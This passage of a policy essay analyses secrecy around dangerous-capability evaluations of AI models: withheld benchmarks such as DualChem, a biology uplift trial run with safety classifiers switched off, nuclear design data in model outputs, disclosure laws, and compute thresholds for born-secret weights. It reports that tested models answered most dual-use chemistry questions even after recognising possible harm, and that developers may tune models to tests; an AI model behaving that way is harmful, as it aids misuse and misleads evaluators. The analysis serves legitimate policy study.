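A test can stop working after publication. Its questions and answers spread across the web, developers collect them with other training data, and models learn the answers. A developer may also deliberately tune a model to the test, which raises its score without equally improving its other abilities or its safety.

Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, avoided this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. It developed the test with the Commerce Department center that evaluates AI models. A Scale executive says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the company holds the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale did publish its main findings: the roughly 30 frontier models it tested were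 generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models answered in most cases even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

Scale did this through ordinary confidentiality. Classification would add criminal penalties for a leak, but leaking most of these questions would mainly spoil the test. An official would have to explain why a spoiled test harms national security, which is easier if the government relies on the test to detect a serious threat and cannot quickly write another.

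A better reason to classify some test sets is that they show what officials are worried about. If a cyber test contained 40 ways to break into power grids but none to break into water systems, an adversary might conclude that the government had overlooked water systems. Hickok criticizes the June order, but she accepts that classifying its benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

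A secret test set is also hard to use, because the evaluator has to enter the questions into the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions end up there too. The agency would need either cleared staff and secure servers at the company or its own copy of the weights. Small developers are less likely to have cleared staff and secure servers, and many would be reluctant to hand over their weights.

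Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test and discovering that an answer key is wrong or that a model reached its goal through a bug in the simulated network. Hickok adds that a developer's own staff and many of the people who protect critical infrastructure might not learn the results if they lack clearances. She also points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

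Outsiders have obtained little of the government's testing framework through the courts. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released 132 pages of records in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the result as "very partly" revealing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

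The public has also lost evaluations that the government used to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the Commerce Department center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator's letter to the White House, points out that the center had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones and found significant security vulnerabilities. American companies considering a Chinese model could use that information, and hiding it from them would do little to protect the United States.

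A government could reduce these drawbacks by publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest private. It could also publish old tasks after replacing them. Outsiders could then check the quality of the work without seeing the current test, although some old tasks would contain attacks that still worked.

### A biology trial with no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked in a secure laboratory on tasks modeled on reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The final product was a gene-carrying virus that makes cells glow green. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading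 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous requests) switched off.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI access succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial did not detect an effect, but this doesn't show that there was none. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

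Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with AI access had more success growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model fitted afterward, AI access multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

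It is hard to describe any damage that publishing the main result would cause. If anything, it would discourage a terrorist from relying on a chatbot. The details could be slightly more useful to him. Participants had trouble assembling DNA because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. An attacker could infer that he should recruit an expert for that stage, but many biologists could have told him the same thing.

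Under Executive Order 13526, an official could not have classified the trial unless the government owned, produced or controlled it. Hong and colleagues voluntarily had an advisory board, which included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, assess the risks of publishing. The board authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A government might want a more independent board, but the procedure shows that experts can review a sensitive study without making it secret.

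A government agency that ran the same trial could meet the ownership condition. If it found no significant effect, it might have reasons to hide that null result, for example because it had asked Congress for money to counter AI-assisted biological attacks. The order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders would struggle to prove that motive. A drafter could therefore include a presumption that null results are open, along with the sample size and the limits of the test. The presumption should not cover a method that is dangerous in itself.

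A published null result should also include a date and the names of the models tested. The newest model in this trial came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst risk from frontier models.

### What silence reveals

If officials publish null results but withhold alarming ones, outsiders will learn to treat a missing result as a sign of danger. Suppose an agency tests 100 models and finds that 20 are dangerous. If it publishes only the 80 reassuring results, anyone who knows the policy can identify the 20 dangerous models.

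The agency could hide them by withholding some reassuring results too. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous and *w* is the share of reassuring results that it withholds, the probability that a model with no published result is dangerous is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

In the example, *p* is 0.2. If the agency withheld a quarter of the reassuring results, it would hide the 20 dangerous models among 20 harmless ones, so the probability would still be 50%. To reduce it to 25%, the agency would have to withhold three quarters of the reassuring results. Its silence about a particular model gives the public no information only if it withholds every result, which returns the probability to 20%. A complete halt to publication, like the one at the Commerce Department center, has this advantage, but the public gets no reassuring results.

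The agency could also hide which models it has tested. If it secretly tested 50 of the 100 models, chosen at random, it would find about 10 dangerous ones and publish about 40 reassuring results. About 60 models would then have no published result, and 20 of them would be dangerous, so a model without a result would have about a 33% chance of being dangerous. But real agencies don't choose at random. According to Semafor, the White House asks leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, so an outsider can guess fairly well which ones the government has tested. Even if the secrecy worked, Congress and customers would not know whether anyone had tested a given model.

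It would be better to decide which parts are open before running the test. One illustrative rule, which no legislature has proposed, is:

Whatever the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, the fact that it took place, the harm it concerned, the score, the number of attempts, the main conditions and the known limits are unclassified. Transcripts, methods and findings may be classified if they would materially help someone cause that harm or defeat a safeguard.

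Under this rule, a missing score would mean only that someone had broken the rule or was late. The government would have to publish some alarming scores, but attackers can usually find out what a public model does by trying it. A score for an unreleased model is more sensitive because a spy could use it to decide what to steal. The agency could delay those scores until release or for a fixed period, as long as it delayed reassuring and alarming scores equally. But defenders might need that time to prepare. AISI published its Mythos results even though Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release.

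Officials would still have to be careful about how much detail they gave. Reporting that a model completed 22 of 32 steps gives a useful warning, but listing the ten steps it failed would help an attacker decide where to use a human expert.

### Nuclear design data in outputs and test results

Existing law may already make some privately produced test results secret. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton conclude from the *Progressive* case that a model giving instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it draws only on public sources. If the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected this, either could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

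They think the legal status of the model itself depends on whether its weights are public. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the whole model might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the secrets in it, or only the weights responsible for them might be. For a model behind a service with effective filters, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Classifying only some of the weights would be hard because a network usually spreads information across many weights that also serve other purposes.

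This is a legal argument by analogy, and its main judicial support is a 1979 injunction that doesn't bind other courts. A developer would still be unwise to ignore the argument when planning to test a model's nuclear knowledge. Suppose an uncleared tester asks a model 20 questions about weapon design and gets 20 confident answers, but can't tell which are right. A cleared scientist could tell her, but by confirming an answer he might disclose Restricted Data. If he gave her only the total, a score of 12 out of 20 wouldn't show which answers to trust, but a score of 20 out of 20 would confirm them all to anyone with the transcript. Under the illustrative rule above, nuclear scores would therefore need an exception or less exact reporting.

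Testing could also expose the developer to legal risk. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks to argue that it had reason to believe its model's outputs could injure the United States. A developer that tested carefully might produce much more such evidence than one that didn't test. Congress could remove the incentive to avoid testing by protecting developers who promptly report such results to the Energy Department. Zhang and Henderson ask for guidance on how to test for embedded nuclear information and for a clear process that smaller developers could use too.

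The White House planned such tests in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gave the Commerce Department the lead on voluntary unclassified testing but reserved nuclear risks for the Energy Department. It told the Energy Department to seek to build facilities that could run tests with Restricted Data. The department was to complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model at an appropriate classification level. Testers would try the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. The department would report to the president at least once a year, including on any steps needed to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data.

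These instructions don't show what the department did. The White House rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement directs defense and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" for review before any publication, but doesn't repeat the instructions on nuclear tests.

The 2024 memorandum also ordered a plan for classified chemical and biological tests, with safeguards against anyone mistaking them for offensive weapons development. Secrecy makes that mistake more likely. If a foreign government learned that US laboratories were secretly testing whether AI could help make a pathogen, it might not believe the purpose was defensive.

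Export law could cover transcripts about other weapons, even those that never leave the company. Just Security explains that when a foreign employee in the United States obtains controlled technical data from an internal model, the company may have made a "deemed export". Evaluators are especially likely to face this problem because internal models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends the control plans that universities and defense contractors already use, which include logs, staff screening and training.

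### Duties to report risks, and redaction

A classification rule could also conflict with laws that require developers to disclose what they find. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) analyzes four state bills, from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. Each would have required developers to publish a safety protocol with details of their tests and results. These were drafts, and the enacted laws may differ.

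All four bills let developers redact information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. A company could therefore comply with a federal secrecy rule by blacking out the classified parts. It would have to describe and justify each redaction as far as it could without revealing what it had removed. Under every bill except California's, the attorney general could request the unredacted version, but the bills did not specify what the attorney general could then do with it. The Illinois and Michigan bills also required an outside audit at least once a year.

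Hattingh is mainly concerned with trade secrets, which can include almost any commercially valuable information that a company keeps private. Even the fact that a model has reached a certain capability could qualify. He proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the state challenge redactions. These changes would still allow redactions for national security. A company could therefore remove an embarrassing test result and cite national security, and an attorney general without a clearance would probably ask few questions.

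A simple check would be to require the company to say whether the passage had been classified by a federal official or under a federal guide, and to give the date and level. The state could then ask the federal agency to confirm this. A company that redacted something on its own judgment would have to say so, and the state could challenge the redaction in the ordinary way.

Promises of confidentiality also affect what a government can disclose later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency would infringe a company's property rights by publishing pesticide data that the agency had promised to keep secret, but that it could publish data the company submitted after a new law ended the promise. Hattingh concludes that states should write exceptions for safety information now, before AI companies come to expect secrecy. A federal agency that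 promises secrecy to persuade developers to volunteer for tests could create the same expectation.

Federal law might displace state duties altogether in the nuclear field. Zhang and Henderson note that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information. Their example is a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties. This argument would not remove state duties to report on cyberattacks or biology.

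European law is harder to reconcile with US secrecy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to EU officials. Redacting a public document doesn't help when the regulator needs the details. A US company could not lawfully send a classified finding to EU officials unless the US government authorized it, perhaps under an agreement for sharing classified information. The company could also run its own test with public methods and report that result, but only if the US rule classified the government's methods and not the finding.

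## Compute thresholds for a born-secret category

Weights, recipes and test results all belong to particular models, so a secrecy law has to identify the models it covers. A born-secret rule has to do this before any official has seen the model, so it needs a property that the developer can check alone. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written FLOP. A compute threshold is a rule that applies once this total passes a stated number. One illustrative version, which no legislature has proposed, is:

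"The weights of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are secret from their creation, whoever holds them."

Drafters favor compute thresholds mainly because a developer can estimate compute before training, without testing anything. A capability test needs a working model, and by the time a company has one, copies of the weights may be on many machines. Compute is also expensive, so companies already budget for it and keep records. DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model imply a price of about $2 per hour for one processor. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million processor-hours and cost about $139 million. A threshold at that level would exempt nearly every university and small company.

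### Estimating the compute of a training run

For language models, engineers use the approximation

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

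Counting total instead of active parameters can greatly overstate training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times as much.

The formula leaves out some operations, such as the comparisons between words that attention makes in long texts, but an auditor can check its result against the hardware used. Dividing the formula's estimate for V3 by the run's 2.788 million processor-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each processor. That is roughly a third of the chip's advertised speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a plausible rate for a large run. A company that reported a tenth of its true compute would have trouble reconciling that figure with its electricity bills or its cloud provider's records.

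Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters (*N* = 2 × 10¹¹) on 50 trillion tokens (*D* = 5 × 10¹³). The formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the illustrative threshold. If the company then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which crosses the threshold and makes the model secret.

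### What the total should include

That result depends on how the law counts reinforcement learning. The model first writes answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the company then trains it on those answers, which takes about six. If the company trains on every answer once, writing them accounts for a quarter of the 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the law counted only the training, reinforcement learning would add 3.75 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 9.75 × 10²⁵, and the model would stay just under the threshold.

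Synthetic data raises a similar question. If another model with a trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of the training tokens, generating them took 10²⁵ operations. But companies discard much of what their models write. If the company kept only a tenth of the text, generating all of it took 10²⁶ operations, which equals the threshold. The drafter can justify counting the discarded text too, because selection is part of what makes the remaining text valuable.

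A distilled model is harder to count. Suppose a small student model has 20 billion active parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens that the company's 1.1 × 10²⁶ model wrote. The answer could be any of these:

- 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for the student's own training
- 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the law also counts the writing of the tokens
- about 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if it also counts the teacher's training

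Only the last total exceeds the threshold. Counting the teacher's training would cover every cheap model that a large company distills for phones and customer service, while leaving it out would exempt a student model that had acquired the teacher's most dangerous abilities. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate clause covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

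For a merged model, the main risk is double counting. Suppose two teams start from the same model, which took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, each spend another 10²⁵ improving it, and then average the resulting models. Adding the two teams' totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁶, but only 7 × 10²⁵ operations went into the merged model, because the total counts the original training twice.

An abandoned run should count toward the threshold only if something from it ends up in the final weights. If a company discards a faulty run after 4 × 10²⁵ operations and starts again from random numbers, the discarded run contributes nothing to those weights. If it resumes from a checkpoint, the operations before the checkpoint count. A discarded run may still have taught the engineers which settings fail, but that knowledge is part of the recipe.

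The law would also need an exception for public models. Otherwise, someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on plumbing repair manuals would create a state secret.

A workable count would therefore include every operation used to train the weights or generate their training data. It would count the training of shared ancestor models once, and exclude discarded runs and the training of models that anyone can already download. Distilled models would need a separate provision like New York's. The law should also specify that an operation counts the same at any precision, or companies will argue about whether a 4-bit operation is a quarter of a 16-bit one.

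### The export classification 4E091

The closest US precedent is an export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. It gives each controlled item a classification number, which is a label in an export catalog and does not make the item secret. In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) created number 4E091 for model weights.

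The entry covered the weights of advanced closed-weight models, whose developers had not published them. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it would "initially" apply to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Exporters needed a license for every destination, as LexBlog also reported. By default, BIS would deny licenses for users headquartered outside 19 listed places, which included the United States, Taiwan, Japan and much of Western Europe.

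The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad, including modified weights from fine-tuning or compression, if the data center used certain chips subject to US export rules. It separately let approved data centers fine-tune a covered model if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the original training operations. For the model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 2.75 × 10²⁵, more than eight times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3.

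A developer could leave the system by publishing its weights. The conditions for approved data centers also stated that they did not prevent intentional publication of weights, data or code. Allowing publication suits a rule meant to control sales and transfers, but a secrecy law has to prevent it.

4E091's threshold could also rise as open models improved. A note exempted any model trained with fewer operations "than the number needed to train an artificial intelligence model as capable" as the most advanced published one. If the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the effective threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶. This is sensible, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download an equally good one.

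The wording would cause trouble in a secrecy law, however, because the note compares operations rather than abilities. Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company used a better method to train a far more capable closed model with 1.5 × 10²⁶. If "the number needed" means the number the published model's developer used, the closed model is exempt. If it means the number needed to match the published model with the best current methods, that might be 5 × 10²⁵, and the closed model is covered. The rule also described the comparison inconsistently, as "an aggregate" of common benchmarks in the note and "an average" in the procedure for asking BIS to confirm an exemption. An engineer who could go to prison for a wrong answer would need to know which tests to use and how to combine them.

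4E091 no longer exists. Its history is as follows:

1. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.
2. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.
3. A year later, the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.
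4. The formal rescission came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. BIS invited comments for 60 days, but the rescission applies in the meantime.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes both the control on weights and the provision on foreign-produced weights. BIS says the government never enforced the earlier rule. The earlier rule therefore gives a drafter useful text but no evidence of how companies would have counted their operations or how BIS would have caught a false count.

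The government still uses compute thresholds, but now applies them to hardware. Under the November rule, according to Holland & Knight, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that provides more than a stated amount of remote computing power to Chinese companies and certain others. Commerce's June directive restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable named the two models, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), and did not use a compute threshold. Naming a model avoids every counting problem above, but officials have to know that the model exists.

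### The purposes of existing thresholds

Other laws use thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations for different purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's bill used the same threshold, as did President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

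| Measure | Line in operations | Main consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer must test the model, secure it and report serious incidents to officials |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer must report serious safety incidents and publish information about the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶, and compute costing over $100 million | Large developer must have a safety protocol and report incidents |
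| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10²⁶ | Developer had to tell the federal government about training plans, security and test results |
| 4E091, rescinded | 10²⁶ | Exporter needed a license |

None of these measures makes information secret, and several require developers to disclose it, so a born-secret rule with the same threshold could prohibit disclosures that a state law requires. The EU threshold is much lower than the American ones. The model in the worked example would cross 10²⁵ after about 8 trillion tokens, a sixth of the way through its first stage of training, but would not cross 10²⁶ until reinforcement learning.

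A low threshold makes sense in the EU law because developers can contest the presumption it creates, and the European Commission can change the number. Under the Act's introductory text, developers should also count compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A US secrecy law could use these counting rules but would have little reason to use the same thresholds. Legislators chose those to decide who should write reports, and a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken classification.

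### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. It will need 10²⁵ after

*t* = 1 / log₁₀ *g*

years. At a threefold yearly gain, that takes about 2.1 years, and at a sixfold gain about 1.3 years. A company could then train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute and remain far below the line.

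Estimates of the yearly gain vary a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead used the prices of running models and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the gain from better methods, the paper considered only open models, where competition affects prices less, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain was a factor of around 3 a year.

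*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same kind of estimate, 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It relies on work by Gundlach's group, so the two figures don't confirm each other. It also cites price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but these partly reflect cheaper hardware, pricing changes and distillation, so a drafter shouldn't use them to predict training compute.

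| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 years (1.4 to 3.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3 | 2.1 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.22 (1.54 to 6.75) | 2.0 years (1.2 to 5.3) |

The central estimates agree well, but the intervals are so wide that a compute threshold could become mostly meaningless in little more than a year or last for five. Older evidence from image classification is just as uneven. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the compute needed to match an early image classifier fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, which implies a halving roughly every 15 months. It also cites an estimated halving time of nine months.

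Algorithmic progress may be too uneven for a threshold that falls on a schedule, for example by two thirds each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depended on scale. For very small models, trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations tested together produced an improvement of only about 7.9 times. A schedule based on the average could therefore be too strict for years and then much too lenient after one discovery.

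Another drawback of a lower threshold is that it would cover more models, and the number of large models is growing. In a 2025 paper, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 would exceed 10²⁵. These ranges are 90% intervals and depend on investment and hardware trends continuing. Even at the higher threshold, a born-secret rule might make dozens of commercial models secret within a few years, and every data center that ran one would need clearances.

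So the law would need a lower threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but a higher one to keep the number of secret models manageable. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this version was 14 to 16 models a year. That number stays manageable, but a developer would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which many of them don't publish. A government could announce the current threshold, but that would reveal the size of the largest run, which might itself be secret.

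### Smaller training runs and more compute at run time

Even among models from the same company, more training compute doesn't always mean more capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI got better returns from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. The dip may have been temporary, since Epoch expected later models to use more compute again. But a born-secret rule with a compute threshold between the two models would have classified GPT-4.5 and not the more capable GPT-5.

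Compute used at run time is a more lasting problem. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, try a problem many times or keep working for days without changing its training compute total. In the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. The same weights were therefore more dangerous at 100 million tokens than at 1 million.

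Developers can also trade training compute for run-time compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce the compute needed at run time by a factor of about 10. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a company could train with a tenth of the compute and compensate by using roughly 3 to 10 times as much on each answer. That would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but an intelligence agency with one important target might easily afford it.

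The law can't solve this by adding run-time compute to the total. Users decide how long a model runs, often after its release, so the same model file could be unclassified at one company and classified at another. The law could instead set a lower threshold for training compute, but that would cover many more harmless models.

### When secrecy would begin

"From its creation" is ambiguous for a model that takes months to train. Secrecy could begin when the company plans the training run, when the total compute used passes the threshold, or when the model is finished.

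Classifying a model when its training run is planned is safest for security, because the company could arrange clearances and protected buildings before the weights exist. The formula makes this possible, since the company has to choose *N* and *D* in advance. EU law already works partly this way, as a developer has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the EU's threshold. However, if a company plans 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but stops at 8 × 10²⁵ because the results are disappointing, it will have treated an ordinary model as a state secret for months.

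Classifying the weights from the crossing point follows the wording of the law most closely, but it works badly. In the worked example, the model reaches 10²⁶ after four fifths of its reinforcement learning. If that stage consists of 10,000 equal updates, the weights become secret at update 8,000. An employee could lawfully send someone abroad the weights from update 7,999, although nobody could distinguish them in use from those at update 8,000. The company may also have shared the model with contractors or customers months earlier, when its total training compute was only 6 × 10²⁵.

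A customer could cross the compute threshold without knowing it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a developer sells private access to the weights of a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵. If a bank uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to teach the model to read loan applications, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁶. The bank has then created classified information on a rented computer, and none of its staff have clearances. A law could require developers to state a model's total whenever they share its weights, but the bank would still have to add its own operations.

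Classifying a model only once it is finished would be simplest to administer, but it would leave late checkpoints unprotected, and those are worth stealing. Companies could also argue at length about when a model was finished, because they keep updating their models after release.

A rule that combines the planned compute with the point of crossing avoids most of these difficulties. A developer would notify the government before starting any run it expected to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and secrecy would apply provisionally to the weights from a stated point in that run. If the run ended below the threshold, secrecy would lapse automatically. If a run crossed the threshold unexpectedly, secrecy would extend back to any checkpoint the developer still had, but the law would not punish people for having shared one earlier. Unlike the nuclear exception for isotope separation, this rule would give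 researchers a number to check.

Cloud providers could help enforce this by adapting a check from the rescinded export rule. In that rule, BIS told providers to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model that 4E091 would cover, and to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. Providers could similarly ask any customer who booked enough processors for a covered run whether it had notified the government.

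### What would become secret

The rule also has to define which information becomes secret when a model crosses the threshold. If it copied the Atomic Energy Act and covered all data "concerning" a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would include the model's name, its price, every answer it gave to a customer and any newspaper review of it. Existing information would also become secret. If training crossed the threshold at update 8,000, an architecture document that 300 employees had read two years earlier would become secret at that point, and some of those employees would by then work for competitors.

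A threshold is especially unsuitable for recipes because researchers develop them on small models. A company might run 1,000 experiments of 10²² operations each to choose its settings. Together they take only 10²⁵ operations, and each takes less than a thousandth of the threshold. Under the "concerning" version, the settings would become secret only once the company used them in the large run. A university that found the same settings independently could publish them until somebody trained a large enough model with them.

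The choice of scope also affects whether the law would survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on the litigation over Bernstein's encryption software, in which, by their account, an appeals court would not treat object code as speech because such code instructs a machine. A file of a trillion numbers is at least as hard for people to read as object code. The case isn't binding precedent and the question remains open, but a ban on sharing weights looks easier to defend than a ban on explaining how they were produced.

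The best trigger would therefore cover only weights and any file from which someone could restore them. Recipes can have their own list entries that don't depend on compute. There is a case for also covering the complete configuration of a large run, since it exists in one place and is useful mainly to someone with similar hardware. The security conditions in BIS's 2025 rule treated weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as equally sensitive, but they governed how approved data centers protected their computers and didn't prohibit researchers from publishing a technique.

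### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, compute remains the most practical way to identify models that deserve attention before they are trained. Companies can estimate it, auditors can check it, and a threshold excludes nearly everyone who is not building a very large model. Under a vague rule about "dangerous AI", small developers would have to guess whether it covered them, and those who guessed wrong could face prosecution.

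A compute threshold also works better for new capabilities than for old ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance, but also lets the largest investors reach higher performance with the same budget. The companies with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first. A threshold near the top of the compute range can cover those discoveries, even though it misses later models that match them with less compute. This suits a secrecy rule, because rivals don't yet have the capability when it is first discovered.

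The filter still misses some models at any level a drafter is likely to choose. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, used about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Specialized models can be much smaller, so Executive Order 14110 set a line of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general line. The filter also catches harmless models, such as one trained to make films with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. And *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that training at this scale takes talented engineers, so a company without them could cross the line and still produce a poor model.

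These errors are tolerable in a law that only requires companies to notify the government or secure a file. The developer of a harmless film generator would have to file some paperwork and improve its security. Under a born-secret rule, the same mistake could prevent the company from selling its product and force it to remove foreign engineers from the project. A government that wanted to use a compute threshold could limit the harm by making the secrecy provisional and giving officials a short, fixed period to test the model. If they didn't confirm the secrecy in writing before the deadline, the developer could treat the weights like any other commercial file.

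## Capability thresholds and official designation

A compute threshold treats a model that makes films and a model that breaks into networks alike if they take the same number of operations to train. A law could instead use a capability threshold, which covers a model once tests show that it can do a specified task, or designation, in which an official names the models covered. Either approach can distinguish the two, but usually only after a company has a working model to examine.

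### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The United States already has a capability threshold, although it doesn't make models secret. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do the following:

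1. Develop a classified benchmarking process that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. Determine the threshold at which a model should be a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. Share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".
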